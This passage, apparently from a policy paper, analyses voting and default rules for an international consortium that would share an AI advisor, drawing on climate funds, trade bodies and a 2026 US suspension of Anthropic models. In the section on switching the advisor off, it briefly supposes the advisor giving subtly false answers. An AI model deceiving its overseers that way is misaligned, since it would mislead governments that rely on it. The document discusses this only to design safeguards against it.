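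China's new World AI Cooperation Organization is much more open to developing countries. It is based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them. Togo, Sudan and Vietnam signed later that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China had ratified the agreement by November, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), a personal page relaying a Chinese foreign ministry briefing.

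According to the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), the Council needs two-thirds of the member states for a quorum and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. With 38 members, a quorum is 26, so 18 votes could be enough if all 26 voted. The Council considers geographical balance when it elects its chair, but the agreement does not divide the members into blocs.

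If each state has one vote, as this wording suggests, Togo's vote would count as much as China's. But a vote in the Council would not give Togo a say over the models that Chinese companies build, because the organisation's declared work is cooperation and help for developing countries. China's contribution includes 5,000 training places over five years.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that developing countries should seek rotating leadership posts and regional working groups "with real decision-making power". Of these proposals, this one comes closest to regional seats, but it would redesign the forums where governments discuss AI without settling who controls a particular system.

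| Plan | Who votes | What counts | What other states receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | The founders and other countries that invest | Equity, plus a count of founders for major decisions | Profits, limited access to models, promises about sovereignty |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders | Number and class of shares | Whatever governments or charities pass on |
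| Draft superintelligence treaty | The United States and China | Agreement of both | A possible invitation to discussions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member states | Consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | The option to join |

### The United Nations

According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and only seven took part in all of them. Most of the 118 were in the Global South. The UN's AI bodies are open to all of these countries.

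The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, bringing together governments, companies, academics and campaigners. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, presented a preliminary report there. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

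In February the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In Geneva he announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for sharing expertise. He is now stepping down, and in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) see building on these initiatives as a key task for his successor.

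None of these bodies controls an advanced AI system. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, the panel assesses evidence, and the fund would pay for capacity in developing countries. The fund is the AI proposal most like the Multilateral Fund because it would move money from richer to poorer countries, and governments could give it the same kind of board, with equal votes for donors and recipients. Recipients would then share control over grants for computers and training, but they would have no vote over the models run on those computers.

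The sums are also small compared with the cost of advanced AI. If all $3 billion went into MacAskill's trillion-dollar project instead, it would buy a 0.3 percent share, less than a third of what one board seat requires.

### Benefits or votes?

For a small country, money and access may be worth more than a vote. Togo's 0.03 percent of the vote would almost never change a decision, whereas $300 million would pay for many clinics. A government also receives a fixed share of profits even if it cannot send enough experts to follow the negotiations. At the GEF, recipients held a veto in 2005 but still accepted an allocation system that many of them opposed. At Intelsat, developing countries got cheap and reliable service from a system that others had designed.

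Insisting on votes could also prevent an agreement. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat only two years after the American satellite law, partly because so few countries took part in the talks. If nearly 200 states demanded control over an AI project, the most likely builder might leave the talks and finish the project alone, and the states that had asked for votes would have neither votes nor guaranteed benefits.

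But a country without votes depends on the members to keep every promise made to it. Under MacAskill's plan, the members vote on whether a non-member is in good standing. If they accused Togo of training a forbidden model, it could lose its profits, its access and its AI trade in one vote. The members could also lower the training limit enough to forbid ordinary university projects, or open only their weaker models to outsiders. A finance ministry would notice if the profits stopped arriving. But if the members broke their promise about sovereignty, a country facing a far more capable AI might have no way to make them keep it.

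Some decisions would affect non-member countries without taking away any of these benefits. For example, the members would choose the values that developers train into the system, and people elsewhere would live with the results. A share of the profits would not let a non-member government object to those values before the project adopted them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres said at the founding of the Shanghai organisation, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

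A narrower vote could protect the benefits. The Green Climate Fund's board can exclude particular developing countries from grants only by consensus. The founders of an AI project could similarly require the consent of most countries in good standing before cutting their profits, restricting their access or changing the test of good standing. The founders would keep control of the project and could still act quickly on everything else. Non-contributing states would have a veto over losing promised benefits, but no say over what the AI was trained to do.

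## What would a board vote control if the shared asset were an AI advisor?

The funds' boards vote on money that sits in a bank account, and the bank pays out what they approve. An advisor would run in somebody's data centre, under the laws of the country where the centre is located, and a board vote would have little effect if the host could ignore it. In June 2026, the United States government showed how this might happen. Three days after the American company Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreigners, and by that night no customer could use either model.

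### How an advisor differs from a fund

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that gave no details of the national security concern. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

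Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government used export controls, which required a licence for any export of the models. It didn't need shares in the company or a seat on its board. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A consortium's treaty could forbid the host to do anything similar, but the host would still control the roads to the building and the power lines into it.

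Boards are also slow. The Multilateral Fund's committee meets only two or three times a year. Under the GEF's procedure, a member who demanded a formal vote on the June suspension would have got one around December, five months after the models were available again. A factory can wait half a year for its grant, but an emergency involving an AI advisor could not wait that long, so the advisor's board would have to write its emergency rules in advance and let somebody else apply them.

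An advisor would be harder to oversee than a fund because its work would be more secret. Delegates to a fund can read the project papers before they vote, but governments would want to keep their questions to an advisor private. Its operator would still have a safety reason to keep copies. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. An advisor's operator would presumably do the same. It would then know what every finance ministry was worried about, and the board would have to rely on its reports.

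Judging an advisor also takes rarer skills. If the Multilateral Fund's members doubt that a foam factory needs $9.00 per kilogram, they can ask an engineer. In June the American government and Anthropic disagreed about whether one jailbreak mattered. Anthropic, which is an interested party, says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the attack code. Even with the evidence in front of them, the two sides took more than two weeks to settle the matter. A delegate from a small ministry would have had to choose which side to believe. With a superhuman advisor, the best-qualified expert might be the advisor itself, which is a problem if the board is trying to decide whether to trust it.

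Finally, some mistakes are permanent. A fund can withhold the next instalment from a bad project, but nobody can take back a published answer or a stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights at a few sites and warns that securing them against the most capable governments could take many years. A refusal is easier to undo because the advisor can answer next month, although that may be too late for a health ministry in an epidemic.

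### If the board cannot agree

When a fund's board deadlocks, new grants stop and recipients go without the money. A shared AI advisor's charter could require that, during a deadlock, the advisor keep running for everyone under the existing rules or be switched off until the board agrees. If the charter requires neither, the host may keep using the advisor while the others wait.

In June 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 became unavailable to every customer. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 five days before foreign users regained access to Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its national security systems. A foreign central bank with equally weak systems had no say in that timetable.

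A state has little reason to end a deadlock if it can still use the advisor. Suspending the advisor for everyone gives the non-contributing states more bargaining power, because the contributors are probably the heaviest users. But rich countries have laboratories and other AI systems to fall back on, so a poor country may still be the first to give in.

The World Trade Organization's dispute system uses opposite defaults for rulings and appointments. A panel's ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it or one of the parties appeals. But any member can block the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body, which hears the appeals. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that on 23 June the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies. The EU's diplomatic service dates the loss of guaranteed binding rulings to December 2019 (EEAS, *EU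 Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). A losing government can now stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. An advisor could fail in the same way if appointing its director, its auditors or the holders of its keys required everyone's approval, because one state could shut it down by blocking an appointment.

Negotiators sometimes reverse a default on purpose. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains that the drafters wanted to stop any permanent member from vetoing the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure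 in 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

Russia and China disputed the Europeans' right to start the process. A well-drafted default can settle the legal result without convincing powerful states that they have to respect it. For a shared AI advisor, that would be a worse problem if an unconvinced state had the computers running it.

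### Sixty states and one advisor

An invented consortium, larger than the earlier one, has 60 member states. State A provides 50 percent of the money, state B provides 20 percent, ten small contributors provide 3 percent each, and the other 48 states pay nothing.

Under the GEF's rule, a decision needs votes from 36 states that together contributed 60 percent of the money. The table compares this rule with those of the two parity boards and with voting by investment, assuming that everyone votes and that A has a seat.

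| Rule | Can A block alone? | Fewest non-contributors that can block | What A needs to pass a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEF's double weighted majority | Yes | 25 states | B or four small contributors, and 36 states in all |
| Board of 7 + 7 | No | Four seats, for about 27 states | Nine other members, with a majority in each group |
| Board of 12 + 12 | No | Four seats, for 16 states | 19 other members, with fewer than four noes in either half |
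| Votes by investment, over half to pass | Yes | They cannot block | Any one other contributor |

Under the GEF's rule, A, B and 34 non-contributors can pass a decision, with exactly 36 states and 70 percent of the money. A, four small contributors and 31 non-contributors can also pass one, with 62 percent of the money. B matters less than its payments suggest, because A can replace it with four states that together pay 12 percent. Without A, the other 59 states can't pass anything even if they all agree, since they have only half the money.

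A would most like votes to be allotted by investment. But if it needed something from the 48, such as help in tracking down stolen copies of the model, and had to offer them a share of control in return, the GEF's rule would give away the least. A would have to win over at least 24 non-contributors to get anything adopted, even with every other contributor on its side, but nobody could force a decision on it. On a parity board A would have one vote despite paying half the bills, and the board could cut off its access to the advisor unless three other contributors voted no with it.

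The small contributors might prefer parity because, on the board of 12 + 12, each would have the same vote as A for 3 percent of the cost. They and the 48 could press for parity together, but A could respond by offering less money, as donors to the funds have done.

A's veto under the GEF's rule would last only while it had provided more than 40 percent of all contributions. If others added money equal to a quarter of the original total and A added nothing, A's share would fall to exactly 40 percent. The other contributors would then have the 60 percent they needed to pass decisions without A. For an AI system that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, a quarter of the total would be a lot to raise.

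### Four decisions

No single rule suits every decision the board would have to make. The table lists arrangements that would give the 48 some influence over four decisions, with the main drawback of each arrangement.

| Decision | If nobody agrees | Rule for overriding that | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out questions | The charter's shares continue | GEF's rule | Slow to adapt in an emergency |
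| Refusing a category of question | A staff refusal lapses after 90 days | Board of 7 + 7 | Four members of one group could reopen something dangerous |
| Publishing an answer | It comes out after 90 days | Small panel, with a majority in each group | Some answers would help attackers |
| Suspending the system | It stays off | Board of 7 + 7 | False alarms, and users without the advisor |

#### Sharing out the questions

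So far, builders have mostly chosen who gets a powerful model first. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos to 40 companies it considered critical to protect, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and gave British banks access at the end of April 2026. If an advisor's board voted on access every year, and the owners' plan took effect whenever the board failed to agree, the 48 would gain nothing from their power to block plans.

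The 48 states that pay nothing would do better with fixed shares in the charter. Suppose the advisor can answer 600,000 long questions a year. The charter divides a fifth of them equally among all 60 states, which gives each state 2,000, and divides the rest in proportion to what each state pays. A gets 242,000 questions, B gets 98,000 and each small contributor gets 16,400. The 48 together get 96,000, or 16 percent of the total.

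If changing the shares required a vote under the GEF's rule, any 25 non-contributors could protect those 96,000 questions by blocking the change, and the advisor would keep answering while the board argued. The parity boards would protect the shares too, but A would be more likely to sign a charter that also let it protect its own 242,000.

Each state's share would have to guarantee computing time on the current model. Otherwise the owners could give poorer states their full number of questions but answer them with last year's version. Fixed shares would also work badly in a pandemic, when a vaccine laboratory might need questions allotted to a fisheries ministry. A small reserve for the director to hand out would help, and states could lend each other unused time. Letting them sell it would be riskier, because a wealthy state could buy most of it cheaply from governments short of cash.

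#### Refusing a category of question

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter it added in June stops the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

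A company with its own security team can work around such a refusal, but a country with three security experts may not be able to. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* quotes the IMF's warning that developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses". A ban on questions about software flaws would therefore hurt the 48 more than it hurt A.

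Under the GEF's rule, if every category of question started closed and the board had to vote to open it, A alone could keep any category closed. If every category started open and the board had to vote to close it, either A alone or 25 non-contributors together could stop the board from closing off questions about how to make a new pathogen.

Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body can change the rules quickly, but those changes later lapse unless the executive council approves them. Similarly, an advisor's staff could start refusing a category of requests the same day, and the refusal would end after 90 days unless a board with two groups of seven extended it. Non-contributors with four of their group's seven seats could then reopen a category that contributors had closed too cautiously.

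They could also reopen a subject that should stay closed, either by mistake or to extract something in return. The charter would therefore need a short list of subjects, such as biological weapons, that stayed closed until the board voted to open them. Governments would then argue about what the list covered, and vaccine research would be a borderline case. The charter could let licensed laboratories ask the advisor about such cases under supervision.

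A written test would make those arguments easier to settle. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If a health ministry had to show only that its question scored low on a similar scale, it would have a concrete basis for its case.

#### Publishing an answer

Suppose the advisor finds a flaw in software that controls water pumps in thirty countries. If the consortium publishes the finding, engineers can fix the software, but criminals can also use the flaw to attack the pumps. The poorest countries will probably be the slowest to fix it, so the 48 might disagree among themselves about whether to publish.

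A panel with three members from each group could read the answer and decide whether to keep it secret, and the countries with affected pumps could get a private warning at once. A vote of the whole membership wouldn't work, because sixty governments would have to read the answer to make that decision.

If the answer stayed secret until the panel agreed to release it, either group could hide a finding that embarrassed it. The opposite default would be to publish the answer after 90 days unless a majority of each group on the panel voted to withhold it. Contributors could then no longer hide a finding on their own, but any two members from one group could force the release of instructions for an attack before anyone had fixed the pumps. Since nobody can reverse publication, the panel would need a separate rule that kept software flaws secret until the affected countries had made repairs or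 a final date had passed. The closed subjects in the charter would stay secret altogether.

Governments would stop asking the advisor sensitive questions if they thought the panel might publish the answers. The rule could apply only to answers the consortium itself had requested, such as the inspection of the pumps. It would then not cover a contributor's private forecast of another country's debt default, so the 48 would still need to limit who could ask for one.

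#### Switching the advisor off

A safety objection is that these vetoes could stop the consortium from acting when it most needs to. If the advisor began giving subtly false answers, and suspending it required a vote under the GEF's rule, A alone could block the suspension, and so could 25 non-contributors that had come to depend on the advisor.

The best reply is to make suspension much easier than resumption. The Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* already has a rule of this kind. It lets any member state demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Afterwards the council reviews whether the request was an abuse and may consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost. No state used this power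 in the treaty's first twenty-five years, so the article is a precedent for how to write such a rule, not evidence of how well it works.

A single state shouldn't be able to switch off an advisor that sixty states depend on. Suppose each state had a 1 percent chance in any month of wanting to stop it for a bad reason, independently of the others. If one state were enough, the advisor would be stopped in about 45 percent of months. If it took three, the figure would be about 2 percent. Real states act with their allies, so the charter should require at least one of the three to come from each group. Requiring more states would prevent more false alarms, but it would also delay the response to a danger that only two laboratories had noticed.

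The temporary measure that works for refusals would be dangerous for suspensions. If a suspension lapsed after 90 days, a faulty system would start again because delegates had failed to agree about it. The advisor would have to stay off until the board voted to restart it, which would let a minority block the restart until its demands were met. A board of 7 + 7 is safer in this respect than the GEF's rule, because A could not keep the advisor from the other 59 on its own. Four members of either group still could, perhaps to get more questions.

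To reduce that temptation, the charter could require objectors to name the fault and an independent team to test for it. Once the team reported the fault fixed, a simple majority of the board would be enough. In the meantime, the consortium could keep an older advisor running, as Anthropic kept its other models available in June.

Stopping the system also creates safety risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that companies expecting to use the new models were frustrated, at a time when such models were changing how defenders find and fix software flaws. Attackers with another tool would not have had to wait. Countries that depended entirely on the advisor for their defence would be more exposed, so the charter should require access to resume for every member on the same day.

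### What else the charter would need

These rules work only if members know what the AI advisor is doing, understand it and can make the host comply, and voting rules alone don't ensure any of this.

#### Records that the host cannot rewrite

Fixed shares can't be enforced unless someone can check how many questions A has asked. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a way to keep such records for a much more limited system, which helps assess grant applications. For each assessment, secure hardware certifies which model and instructions the system used, and produces digital fingerprints of the application and the result. These go into a log where any deleted or altered entry can be detected. An auditor can verify the record without seeing inside the model. A similar log for an advisor could show how much time each state had used without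 showing what it asked.

Auditors would still need to know that the log entries were true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests re-running random samples of a data centre's declared work to see whether the results match. If the host had falsified 1 percent of the entries, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But no sample from the log would reveal a second copy of the advisor running on chips that the host had never declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise says that monitoring has to cover every place where a model runs. The auditors would therefore also have to inspect buildings and count chips, which they could do only if A let them in.

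#### Experts who work for the poorer members

Both the GEF and the Multilateral Fund pay the travel costs of delegates from developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's terms of reference also require the Multilateral Fund's committee to ensure that it has the expertise it needs. Neither provision gives a delegate from Togo their own expert adviser, and most of an AI advisor's technical staff would come from the countries that built it.

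If the 48 shared twelve seats, the consortium could pay for two experts per seat, chosen by the states that shared it. Their 24 salaries would be a trivial part of the budget. The experts would need enough access to test the advisor themselves, using questions whose answers they already knew. They might not be able to follow its reasoning on a hard problem, but they could notice if it had become less accurate or refused questions from some countries more often than from others. Each additional person with such access would be another target for spies, and A would raise this at once.

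#### More than one pair of hands on the machine

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project of allied states. Members could send questions to the project's model at a shared data centre, or licensed bodies in each country could receive the weights and run the model there. In the invented consortium, the first option would leave 59 states dependent on the host. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that states worried about losing a foreign service keep weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the capacity to run them. Many of the 48 have no data centre that could run an advanced model, so the weights alone would not be enough for them.

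Giving each of the 60 states a copy would also let thieves target any of 60 places and make it impossible to suspend the advisor everywhere. A compromise would be to run it at two or three sites, at least one of them in a non-contributing state. If A shut down its own site, as the United States effectively shut down Fable 5, the others would keep working. They would have less computing power, and A could still refuse to sell them new chips.

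*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that need a regularly renewed operating licence. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew. According to the paper, blocs would probably do this rarely, but being able to do it would help weaker states bargain for slower development or shared technology. With such chips, A could not ignore the blocking power of the 48 in the invented consortium.

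A would very likely object to a remote off-switch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that such a switch could put even allied countries off using the chips that contain it. The paper responds that no government, company or regulator should have sole authority over such controls. A might accept licences on the advisor's chips if three states from both groups had to act together, but would almost certainly refuse them on its other computers.

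#### Who counts as a contributor

A parity board also needs a rule for sorting states into groups. The Multilateral Fund's old classification puts Kuwait with the recipients, which does little harm when the board is making decisions about refrigerators. If the board governed an AI advisor, states would have much more reason to choose their group.

If any state that pays something counts as a contributor, 20 of the 48 non-contributors could each pay one dollar and join the 12 real contributors. They would then be the majority of that group of 32 and could choose all seven of its board members, while their 28 former partners chose the other seven. A could do much the same in reverse, leaving its poorest allies among the non-contributors and helping them win four of that group's seats, which would give A a veto through that half of the board.

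A minimum payment, perhaps 1 percent of the budget averaged over five years, would prevent the first trick. The second is harder to prevent, because a poor ally of A is still a poor state and is entitled to sit with the others. Regional seats would limit it, since A is unlikely to have enough close allies in every region. The charter could also let states change groups only at fixed intervals, so that none could move just before an important vote. The GEF's rule needs fewer precautions, because it counts each state once and each payment once, whichever group the state belongs to.
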